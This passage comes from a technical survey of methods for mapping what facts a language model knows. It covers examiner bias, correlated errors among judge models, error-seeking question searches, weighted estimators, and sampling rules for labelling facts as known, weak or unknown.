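| GPT-4o | 75 | **82** | 71 | 85 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 84 | 49 | **69** | 89 |
| Qwen-3 | 89 | 88 | 86 | **92** |
| Average of all seven targets | 77 | 78 | 71 | 88 |

GPT-4o scored 7 points higher on its own questions than on the mixed test, Qwen-3 scored 3 points higher and Claude-4-Sonnet scored 15 points lower. Bao and colleagues interpret the gains as familiarity and the loss as strictness towards itself, but these changes don't account for the difficulty of the questions. All seven targets did better on Qwen-3's questions than on the mixed test, and Qwen-3 improved the least, though at 89% it also had the least room to improve. Yuan and colleagues' formula, with the mixed test in place of a human-made one, gives a self-bias of about 0.08 for GPT-4o, −0.11 for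 Qwen-3 and −0.12 for Claude-4-Sonnet, so only GPT-4o has an advantage on its own questions.

Claude's loss might come from how the examiners wrote the wrong options. An examiner sees the question with the correct answer labelled as a mistake and has to suggest a different answer. It therefore offers the alternatives it finds most plausible, which the same model or a close relative may later choose. Claude-4-Haiku, from the same family, also lost 13 points on Claude-4-Sonnet's questions. But GPT-4o's gain doesn't fit this explanation, and some of the differences may be due to chance. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests each test had only about 100 questions. If so, changes of 3 or even 7 points could easily be noise.

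Bao and colleagues also report a correlation of only 0.34 between the ranking on GPT-4o's questions and the ranking on the mixed test, and conclude that tests from a single examiner are fundamentally biased. Most of that disagreement comes from Claude-4-Sonnet's fall to 49%. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.84.

Two other projects found no consistent advantage for models from the examiner's own family. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) used examiners from four families to write tasks in which models look for anomalies in text. The average advantage was close to zero, and no family came first on its own test. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) scores AI agents by the effects of their actions in live software, so the examiner's memory has little influence on what counts as success. Models averaged only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family, but individual results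 ranged from 19 points lower to 28 points higher. The model glm-5.1 succeeded on 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the rest.

These results fit the idea that related models' advantage comes mainly from the answer key. When the key comes from a source other than the examiner, related models gain little or nothing on average. But any single target may be an exception, so someone mapping only one model can't rely on that average.

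### Why a committee helps less than it seems

Several examiner models can vote on the answer key, and the vote will correct one model's mistake if the others don't share it. The value of voting therefore depends mainly on how often models make the same mistakes. Their overall rate of agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models often agree when both are right.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA. For multiple-choice questions it has three parts:

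- **Observed agreement**, *c*ₒ, is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. It uses the probability each model gives to every option.
- **Chance agreement**, *c*ₑ, is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy. If *a* and *b* are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and every question has *n* options, *c*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/(*n* − 1).
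- **Similarity** is (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ). It is 0 for models that agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly, always with full confidence. They are both right on 60 and both wrong on 20, and they choose the same wrong option on 16 of those 20, so they agree on 76 questions. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52, so their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5.

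Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade free-text answers without a key, so the graders had to rely on their own knowledge. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after allowing for the models' real accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%. The bias extended to similar models from other families, so using an examiner from a different company doesn't rule it out. In a comparison of 130 models, more accurate models were also more similar to each other, even across developers, so the best models for a committee may also be the most likely to share mistakes.

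Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what a committee is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people served as the key. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than about 2.6. The committee was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. These judgements leave more room for opinion than most facts do, so the exact figures may not carry over to answer keys.

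Similar blind spots appear in mathematics, where answers are easier to check. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%, so testing examiners two at a time can underestimate how often a large group of them will all be wrong. No vote among the models could have produced the right key for those 17 problems. Chen counted a problem if every model was wrong, even if their answers differed, so the vote might have been split.

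Choosing examiners from different families helps a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the rate at which both accept one is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

One study used internal classifiers to detect which claims each of 15 open models treated as true. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Two models that each accept 10% of false claims would be expected to both accept 4.2% of them at the higher correlation and 3.3% at the lower one. Replacing one model with another from the same family that accepts only 5% of false claims would lower this joint rate slightly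 more, to 2.9%. In the data, the joint rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With a second type of classifier, the joint rate was slightly higher across families. When choosing a second model to check a key, its accuracy matters at least as much as its developer.

### Checking the key

The most useful precaution is to make a second answer key, using a source or model that has not seen the first. In the example of 500 questions, suppose a second model is wrong on 60, including 25 of the 50 that the examiner got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the examiner on 15 of those 25. This 60% rate matches the leaderboard data, where questions had four options. Open questions leave more room for different mistakes. The two keys then disagree on 70 questions. Looking up those 70 answers would correct 35 wrong keys and leave 15, cutting the error rate from 10% to 3%. Looking up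 the answers is better than deleting the questions, which would remove many of the facts the examiner doesn't know.

Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that takes less work and requires no sources. A tester turns an answer into a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", and asks both models about each claim separately. If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of their shared errors. It misses any case where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

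The examiner should also come from a different family than the target. If a test compares many models, the tester can recalculate each model's score without the questions its own family wrote. When *DynamicMCPBench* did this, glm-5.1 dropped from 50.3% to 46.4%, level with the model in third place. But models from different families can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A model trained on another's output may also pick up its mistakes. It is safer to measure how similar the examiner and target are on questions with trusted answers before relying on the examiner's answer key.

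The tester can check how much the results depend on any one examiner by dropping each examiner's questions in turn. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, the ranking without Qwen-3's questions had a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking, but the ranking without GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.61. For a single target model, the tester can compare its scores on different examiners' questions, after adjusting for difficulty as Yuan and colleagues do. Neither check will reveal mistakes that all the examiners share.

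Only an audit against sources can find those errors. The auditor needs to check the target's answers as well as the key, because the number of wrong keys isn't enough to correct the score. If a target scores 42% and a tenth of the keys are wrong, it could know anything from 32% to 52% of the answers. Checking a random 100 of the 500 questions would find, on average, two known facts marked wrong and four shared mistakes marked right for the related target. The tester would then lower the target's score by 2 points, with a standard error of about 2 points.

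If the tester already has two answer keys for the questions, the audit should include some questions on which the keys agree. The example has 430 of these, and a sample of 100 would contain three or four of the 15 remaining wrong keys. These errors are worth finding because two models made them independently, so a target model is more likely to repeat them than other errors.

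## Searching for the edge of the target's knowledge

A random sample from a fixed list gives a good estimate of how much the target knows, but it is a slow way to find the facts the target lacks. If the target knows 98% of a list, a tester asking at random needs about 5,000 questions to find 100 gaps. If the gaps cluster so that the target lacks half the facts on some subject, about 200 questions on that subject would find as many. A search uses the target's earlier answers to decide what to ask next.

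Asking the target about everything is rarely affordable. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) worked with a copy of English Wikipedia containing 28.8 million paragraphs. At their rate of 25 questions per paragraph, covering it all would take 720 million questions. They paid about $41 to write 20,000 questions and put them to GPT-4o, so the full set would cost about $1.5 million for that one target.

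### Stochastic error ascent

Song and colleagues call their method stochastic error ascent. They assume a target that fails on one paragraph will probably fail on similar ones. GPT-4o is the examiner. The target can be any model that answers questions, because the method doesn't use the target's internal activity or word probabilities.

1. The program picks 40 paragraphs at random, spread evenly over 13 broad Wikipedia categories.
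2. The examiner reads each paragraph and writes 25 questions with four options each, apparently counting rewordings of the same question. The target sees the topic and the question but not the paragraph.
3. The program keeps each paragraph on which the target gets more than half the questions wrong. These paragraphs are called source errors.
4. For each source error, the program retrieves the 50 most similar paragraphs. To save time, it finds related articles from their summaries and then compares only the paragraphs in those articles.
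5. The program picks 40 of the retrieved paragraphs at random and returns to step 2. It also drops source errors that have led to too few failures.

The main runs lasted 20 rounds, so they covered 800 paragraphs, or one in 36,000.

To compare two texts, the program uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector. The similarity of vectors *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is close to 1 for texts on the same subject.

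The pruning in step 5 uses the average error rate of all the paragraphs that the search reached through a given source error. Suppose the target got 70% of the questions wrong on one paragraph, which then led to three others with error rates of 60%, 40% and 20%. Their average is 40%, below the 50% cutoff, so the program stops looking for paragraphs like the original one.

Because the questions have four options, a target that guesses gets about a quarter of them right. If it knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its error rate is 0.75 × (1 − *k*), so a paragraph passes the cutoff only if the target knows less than a third of the answers.

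To check that the search helps, Song and colleagues replaced the retrieved paragraphs with random ones for four of the targets. The overall error rate barely rose from round to round, whereas with the full method it rose steeply and then levelled off. Without pruning, the search fell behind the full method after a few rounds.

Similarity is still only a rough guide. Song and colleagues also trained a small language model on 4,402 paragraphs to predict from the text alone whether GPT-4o would fail on a paragraph, but its accuracy was below 70%.

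### How many gaps the search finds

Song and colleagues compared their search method, stochastic error ascent, with AutoBencher on eight targets, using 2,000 questions from each method. The average error rate was 0.38 for stochastic error ascent and 0.30 for AutoBencher. The largest reported difference was for DeepSeek-V3, at 0.42 against 0.26.

Some of that difference may come from how obscure the topics are. In its original form, AutoBencher discards unpopular topics, while stochastic error ascent can draw on any part of Wikipedia. GPT-4o failed questions about when James B. Stump received a doctorate from Boston University and which venue hosted an exhibition called "Six Feet Under" in 2007 and 2008. These are real gaps, but a developer choosing training data might prefer a shorter list of gaps that matter to more people.

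The paper reports that the search found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery on the same budget, but the two counts use different units. Song and colleagues counted failed tasks for Automated Capability Discovery, while for their own method they counted source errors, which are paragraphs on which the target got most questions wrong. Automated Capability Discovery also looks for new kinds of task and has no documents to draw on, so it was unlikely to find many missing facts. The comparison with AutoBencher is more informative because it counts wrong answers for both methods.

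### Why a search attracts faulty questions

Five students checked 1,000 questions from the search against the paragraphs they came from, and every recorded answer was present and correct. This shows that GPT-4o copied the facts accurately. The students did not check whether Wikipedia was right, or whether each question had only one good answer for someone who had not seen the paragraph.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that something did go wrong. Song and colleagues took 1,000 questions that GPT-4o had failed and asked them again with the relevant text supplied. GPT-4o got only 28.6% right, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They conclude that the model relied on its memory instead of the text. That may explain some cases, but a score this close to chance looks more like a fault in the test. For example, the supplied text may not have contained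 the answer, or the scoring program may have parsed the replies incorrectly.

Any search for errors will collect faulty questions, because a wrong answer key marks correct answers as errors. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys and the target knows 90% of the facts. It fails 98 of the 980 sound questions and is marked wrong on nearly all of the 20 faulty ones. The faulty questions make up 2% of the test but about 17% of the apparent gaps, and searching for more questions like the ones it failed may raise that share further.

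Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, found a severe case of mislabelling in a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. A Llama 2 model assigned the recorded label a probability below 0.7% for 45 sentences, and 75% of those labels were wrong. With a cutoff of about 5%, 67% of 136 labels were wrong.

An easy precaution is to repeat each failed question with the source paragraph supplied. If the target still fails, a person should check the question before marking the failure as a gap on the map.

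### Leaving room for unexplored subjects

After its first round, stochastic error ascent looks only at paragraphs similar to earlier failures. If none of the first 40 paragraphs leads towards a subject the target is weak in, the search may never reach it. When Song and colleagues started from the 13 categories, the failures of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and o1-mini were mostly in culture and the arts. When they started from paragraphs drawn at random from the whole of Wikipedia, the topics that emerged across six targets were mostly sports, along with music, transport projects and Russian localities. The same models can therefore seem to have different weaknesses depending on where the search begins.

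Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, deal with this by continuing to explore throughout the search. Their program can either ask about a topic unlike those it has already covered or write variations on an earlier question. It arranges the questions in a tree, and the examiner can use web search and run code to write questions and check answers. To choose which branch to extend, the program gives each one a score:

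failure rate + *β* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the program has extended that branch, *N* is the number for the parent branch, and *β* sets how much to favour neglected branches. Suppose *β* is 1 and the program has extended branch A 20 times, with 10 failures, and branch B twice, with no failures. A scores 0.5 + √(ln 22 / 20), or 0.89, and B scores √(ln 22 / 2), or 1.24, so the program tries B. If the target answers two more questions there correctly, B's score drops to 0.89 and A's rises to 0.90, so the program tries A next.

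With GPT-5.2 as the examiner, a search that started from MMLU questions produced a set of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong 68% of the time. This error rate depends heavily on the search. Across 12 target models, the error rate rose with search depth on four of five starting datasets, although the models stayed the same.

### Knowledge Boundary Discovery

The method of Wang and Lu, Knowledge Boundary Discovery, looks for the edge from both sides and needs no answer key. It measures how uncertain the target is while answering, using the probabilities the target gives to possible next words. The measure is entropy:

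*E* = −Σ *P*(*w*) ln *P*(*w*)

The sum runs over every word *w* in the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 if the model assigns all the probability to one next word, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it splits the probability equally between two.

Wang and Lu treat the search as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that acts step by step without seeing the true state of its surroundings. The hidden state here is whether each question falls within the target's knowledge. A round works like this:

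1. The examiner asks a question on the chosen topic. Usually it picks the question with the highest estimated value, but sometimes it picks one at random.
2. The target answers, and the program calculates the entropy of the answer.
3. The program converts the entropy into a probability that the question was within the target's knowledge, 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*E*ₜₕ − *E*))). *E*ₜₕ is a threshold and *β* sets how sharp it is. The list of these probabilities for all the questions so far is the belief state.
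4. The program calculates a reward equal to the change in entropy since the previous answer, |*E*ₚᵣₑᵥ − *E*|, and uses it to update the question's estimated value, which also takes account of later rewards.
5. The episode ends when entropy falls below the threshold or the examiner runs out of turns.

For example, if the threshold is 40 and *β* is 0.1, an answer with an entropy of 30 gets a probability of 0.73, and one with an entropy of 60 gets 0.12.

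Wang and Lu label questions with an entropy of 40 or less as within the target's knowledge and those of 170 or more as beyond it. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 answers fell in between, so they conclude that the zone of uncertain knowledge is narrow. But their search rewards large changes in entropy. Moving from an entropy of 200 to 30 earns 170 points, while moving from 110 to 90 earns only 20, even if the edge lies between those two values. A search with this reward would tend to produce few answers in the middle range, however wide the uncertain zone was.

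Tests of the measure used three existing datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The score averages the accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions that the method flags as unknown. Entropy scored 69.8, 66.6 and 70.2, and the best of seven other methods scored 61.5, 63.0 and 63.1. Another test compared the search with questions from human experts and with random questions from a popular science book, *Hundred Thousand Whys*. Over 50 rounds, the search and the experts both brought the average entropy below 40, with the experts getting there faster, but the random questions never did.

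### What high entropy measures

High entropy in these results may not mean the target lacks knowledge. The open question about limits to human creativity had an entropy of 211, and one about the challenges future telemedicine might face had 206. Even a well-informed target could answer either question in many ways, so it would spread its probability over many possible next words.

The length of an answer also affects whether it counts as known. The entropy of a single word choice cannot exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 13.8 even for a vocabulary of a million words, or 19.9 in base 2. Values of 40 or 170 are possible only if the program adds up the entropy over the whole answer. At an average of 0.5 per word, a 50-word answer scores 25 and counts as known, while a 400-word answer scores 200 and counts as unknown.

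The random baseline may have the same flaw. Questions about why something happens usually need longer answers than questions about a name or date, so their entropy could stay high even if the target knew the subject well.

Dividing uncertainty by the number of words does not fully remove the effect of answer length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) studied a small Llama model on translation, summarisation and arithmetic. In their main examples, uncertainty based on the probability of the whole answer rose with length, while per-word averages fell. In translation, length had almost no relation to quality, so these trends were misleading. They correct for this by fitting a straight line relating uncertainty to length and using only each answer's distance from the line. Where quality does vary with length, as in summarisation and arithmetic, the correction also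 needs some reference answers.

Correcting for length doesn't solve the problem of open-ended questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that uncertainty measures work best when each question is clear and has one answer. Questions with many valid answers raised uncertainty scores even when the model was right, and ambiguous questions lowered them because models settled on one interpretation with apparent confidence. One of Wang and Lu's within-knowledge examples, "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" (entropy 27), may show this second effect, since Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties.

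The opposite error, recording ignorance as knowledge, is the most serious one for a map of facts. Suppose a target has no idea when Stump received the doctorate and chooses evenly among 30 years. Its entropy for the year is ln 30, or about 3.4 nats, and the rest of a short sentence would add little. The total is far below the threshold of 40, so the method would record a blind guess as knowledge. It would also record confident mistakes as knowledge, and these can be very common, as in Aijaz and colleagues' simulation.

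The three datasets could not reveal this because they test whether a method can recognise unanswerable questions, not whether it can find answerable questions whose answers the target doesn't know. Wang and Lu's thresholds seem to separate short, settled answers from long, open ones more than they separate known facts from unknown ones. A search for missing facts should therefore use questions with one short answer and check the replies against an answer key. Entropy can still help decide which questions to ask next.

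### Why a search result is not a rate

As with AutoBencher, the share of wrong answers in a search does not show how much the target doesn't know, even when the questions and answer keys are perfect. Suppose a list has 8,000 common facts, of which the target doesn't know 10%, and 2,000 rare facts, of which it doesn't know 60%. The target doesn't know 800 + 1,200 = 2,000 of the 10,000 facts, or 20%. A search that has learned to favour rare facts asks 400 rare questions and 100 common ones, so the target gets about 240 + 10 = 250 of the 500 wrong, or 50%.

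| | Common facts | Rare facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts on the list | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Facts the target lacks | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 (20%) |
| Questions asked | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 240 | 250 (50%) |
| Chance of asking about each fact | 1.25% | 20% | |
| Facts that each question represents | 80 | 5 | |

The raw error rate is 50%, two and a half times the true figure. To correct it, the tester counts each wrong answer in proportion to the number of facts it represents. If the list has *N* facts, *S* is the set of questions asked, *yᵢ* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and *πᵢ* is the probability that the search would ask about fact *i*, the estimate is

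(1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ* / *πᵢ*, summed over *S*.

In the example, this gives (10 × 80 + 240 × 5) / 10,000, or 20%. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models.

The correction removes the bias but can leave a noisy estimate. Each wrong answer on a common fact counts as 80 facts, so one more or one fewer moves the result by 0.8 percentage points. The same 500 questions could serve different purposes:

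| Questions asked | Gaps found, on average | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 common, 400 rare | 250 | 2.4 points |
| 500 at random from the whole list | 100 | 1.7 points |
| 355 common, 145 rare | about 122 | 1.5 points |

The last row uses Neyman allocation, which assigns questions to each group in proportion to the group's size times the standard deviation of its answers. It gives the most precise estimate of the overall rate but finds half as many gaps as the error-seeking search.

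If the search chooses each question in light of earlier answers, the probabilities change as it goes. Berrada and colleagues use an estimator for this situation. When a program draws *M* questions from a list of *N*, and the *m*th question had a probability *qₘ* of being the next one, its result gets the weight

*vₘ* = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*qₘ*) − 1].

The estimate is the average of the weighted results. If every remaining question is equally likely to be chosen, all the weights are 1 and this is an ordinary average. A question with half that chance of being chosen has a weight of about 2 if the list is long.

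Berrada and colleagues used a second model, sometimes much smaller than the target, to choose which items to label in text-classification tests. Their estimates typically had 25–50% less error than random sampling with the same number of labels. Liu and colleagues had less success with this estimator when models wrote out full answers. If the second model is confident about a question that the target finds hard, the question has a tiny probability of being selected and therefore a huge weight. Liu and colleagues got better results by sorting questions into five groups according to the second model's uncertainty and sampling at random within each group, which reduced the number of labels needed by an average of 22.9%. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) keeps the weights but adds easily obtained predictions of the answers to make the estimate less noisy.

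All these corrections need a record of each question's probability of being selected, and every fact on the list must have a probability above zero. Suppose the search had used 500 questions about rare facts and none about common ones. It would have found 300 gaps, each representing four facts, and the formula would have given 1,200/10,000, or 12%. The estimate would have omitted the 800 common facts that the target lacks.

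Neither search described above meets these conditions. In stochastic error ascent, most paragraphs have no chance of selection in any round after the first, and the chance of reaching a particular paragraph during a run depends on a long chain of earlier failures. In Knowledge Boundary Discovery, the examiner makes up its questions, so there is no list of facts to assign probabilities to. The simplest solution is to set aside part of the budget for a random sample. With 100 random questions and 400 from the search, the random questions alone would estimate the rate in the example with a standard error of 4 percentage points, while the search finds gaps in the target's knowledge.

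### From points to regions

A list of failed questions is hard to use until someone works out what they have in common. Song and colleagues had a language model summarise the failures in two groups of similar errors, but the results included labels as vague as "Inaccurate Data Synthesis". Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, use a more systematic method, which sorts the questions into a tree before looking for weak branches:

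1. A language model describes the skill that each question requires, without mentioning the question's specific content.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. The program divides the questions into clusters with similar vectors, then divides each cluster again, until every question stands alone. At each stage it tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one that separates them best.
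4. A language model names each cluster by summarising the descriptions of the smaller clusters inside it.

The program then works down from the top of the tree. At each cluster, it calculates how likely the target would be to get so few answers right if its true accuracy equalled a threshold set by the tester. If the threshold is 50%, a target with exactly that accuracy has a 17% chance of getting three or fewer answers right out of ten, so such a score could easily be bad luck. It has less than a 1% chance of getting 12 or fewer right out of 40, although the proportion is the same.

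The program reports a cluster as weak only if the cluster and all its sufficiently large subdivisions fail this test. Otherwise it searches the subdivisions. For example, if a target does badly in algebra only because of abstract algebra, the program reports abstract algebra. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

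Zeng and colleagues do not correct for the number of tests, which matters in a large tree. If the program tests 200 clusters at the 5% level and the target's true accuracy is exactly at the threshold in all of them, about ten will look weak by chance. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing for this when choosing the threshold. They also used one set of questions to find weak clusters and another to measure the target's accuracy in those clusters, which was generally still below the threshold.

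EvalTree describes skills, so it might group the question about Stump's doctorate with every other question that asks for a year. To map factual knowledge, a tester would need the model to describe each question's subject, place and period instead.

The edges of a region also need checking. For each group of failures, Huang and colleagues take the cases furthest from the centre and pair each with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. They give these pairs to the language model that describes the weakness, which should keep the description from being too broad. However, for the five targets with reported figures, the clustering program assigned 32% to 51% of failures to no group, treating them as outliers, so a map made only of regions would leave out many individual gaps.

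A model can also appear weak in a region because of how its answers were graded. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In a cluster about ethical and inclusive communication, two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the requests in that cluster were toxic, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused.

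EvalTree assumes that its questions are a fair sample of the subject, but an error-seeking search favors questions the target gets wrong. If a search reports that a target is weak on art exhibitions, the tester should draw new facts about exhibitions at random and test the target on those. Fifty facts would be enough to estimate the error rate on exhibitions with a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points.

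## Deciding from its answers whether the target knows a fact

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. These differences mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of questions, but a map has to label each fact. Testers therefore ask each question several times, compare the replies with an answer key and label the fact by the share that are correct. Entropy, a measure of the target's uncertainty, cannot replace the answer key, because the target can be confident in a wrong answer.

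### Samples and thresholds

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) introduced the usual labels in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, 170 times. The model had no training in following instructions, so each prompt began with four solved questions to show it the format. There were ten different sets of these examples. For each set, the researchers took one "greedy" answer, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, and 16 answers with some randomness. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

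- **Highly known:** every greedy answer is correct.
- **Maybe known:** some greedy answers are correct.
- **Weakly known:** no greedy answer is correct, but at least one random answer is.
- **Unknown:** all 170 answers are wrong.

About 24% of the facts were highly known, 23% maybe known, 17% weakly known and 36% unknown.

To check the labels, they trained copies of the model on some of the facts and tested them on others. No copy answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test facts correctly, whichever facts it was trained on. With fewer than ten sets of examples, more of the facts labelled unknown turned out to be answerable. The labels also predicted which training facts would reduce accuracy. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model got 55.8% of the highly known test facts right, compared with 98.4% after training on highly known facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations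 and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses the four labels.

Aijaz and colleagues use a simpler version with eight randomly sampled answers and no greedy ones. They count a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers are correct, weak if at least 25% are, and unknown otherwise. With eight usable answers, that means six or more correct for known, two to five for weak, and none or one for unknown.

The labels depend partly on luck. If the target has a probability *p* of answering correctly each time, the probability of exactly *k* correct answers out of eight is

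C(8, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁸⁻ᵏ,

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from eight. A fact that the target gets right half the time has 256 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Of these, 37 contain six or more right answers, 210 contain two to five and 9 contain none or one. The fact therefore comes out as known 14.5% of the time, weak 82% and unknown 3.5%. Other values of *p* give these results:

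| Chance of a correct answer | Known | Weak | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 18.7% | 81.3% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 62.9% | 36.7% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 82.0% | 3.5% |
| 75% | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0.0% |
| 90% | 96.2% | 3.8% | 0.0% |

"Unknown" means different things under the two rules. Suppose the greedy answer is always wrong and each random answer has a 1% chance of being right. At least one of 160 random answers will be right 80% of the time, so Gekhman and colleagues would probably call the fact weakly known. Under the eight-answer rule, the same fact is labeled unknown 99.7% of the time.

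Guessing can also make a target appear to know facts it doesn't. A target that picks at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so its knowledge would be labeled "weak" on 63% of the facts it knows nothing about. Lucky guesses are rarer on questions without options, but a target can make the same guess every time. If it says "Cairo" whenever it is asked for an Egyptian singer's birthplace, it will be right eight times out of eight for the singers born there. Sampling more answers would not reveal that the target is guessing, but asking for other details about the same singer might.

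### A map of 791,060 facts

Aijaz and colleagues applied the eight-answer rule to 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. They used GLM-5.2 as the examiner and excluded it from the test so that no target would face questions it had written. For each fact, GLM-5.2 wrote one question in Arabic and one in English, and recorded an answer key and the sentence that supports the answer. The facts cover 13 subject areas and every level of popularity, measured by page views.

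Wrong answer keys are a minor problem here. A judge model compared 1,500 of the keys with their supporting sentences and found no contradictions, although in 12.1% of cases the sentence alone was not enough to determine the answer.

The five targets were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B, all of which anyone can download. The share of facts that were unknown ranged from 67.2% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93.0% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Popularity helped only a little. For every model, at least 58% of the facts in the most popular tenth of the list were unknown. The share of known facts in Arabic nearly doubled from 6.5% for Gemma-4-12B to 12.9% for Gemma-4-31B, but 83.1% were still unknown to the larger model.

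A program graded the replies by searching each one for the expected answer or an alternative name for it. To check how often the program was wrong, Aijaz and colleagues had a language model grade 1,080 replies from each of four targets by their meaning. The program's estimated error rate over all replies was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, 5.8% for Gemma-4-12B, 10.8% for Qwen3.6-35B and 13.4% for gpt-oss-120B.

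Most of the errors were correct answers that the program rejected. For gpt-oss-120B, it wrongly rejected 10.7% of replies and wrongly accepted 2.8%, so it understated the share of correct replies by about 8 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B it understated the share by about 4 points, which is large for a model with only 7% of the Arabic facts in the known and weak groups combined. The map's totals for unknown facts are therefore probably too high, and small differences between models may reflect grading errors.

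**Repeatability.** Aijaz and colleagues also drew eight new answers from Gemma-4-12B for 5,004 of the facts. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of the unknown facts, 93.3% of the known facts and only 59.6% of the weak facts. As the table above shows, a fact with a 50% chance of a correct answer would be labelled weak again 82% of the time, so many of the weak facts must lie close to a threshold. Some were probably facts that the model almost never gets right but answered correctly by luck, since there are so many such facts. A weak label is therefore unreliable for an individual fact, though the total number of weak facts is more stable.

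**Fewer samples.** Generating eight answers per question takes a lot of computing. The whole project used about 9,950 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, so Aijaz and colleagues checked how much they could learn from one answer. When that answer was wrong, the eight-answer label was "unknown" 91–97% of the time. Labeling every fact "unknown" would have matched the eight-answer label 71–88% of the time.

How reliably a wrong answer shows that the target doesn't know a fact depends on how many of the listed facts it knows. Suppose a target correctly answers 90% of questions about facts it knows and none about facts it doesn't. If it knows 10% of the listed facts, about 99% of its wrong answers concern facts it doesn't know. If it knows 80%, that share falls to about 71%.

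One answer was much worse at separating known from weak facts, and Aijaz and colleagues recommend using at least four for this. They suggest asking every question once, then sampling more answers only for facts the target appears to know. They estimate that this would cut the cost of labelling to between a third and a half of the original for the models that reason before answering, and to less than a fifth for Gemma-4-12B. However, if the target gets a fact right half the time, its first answer would be wrong half the time, and the fact would not be tested again.

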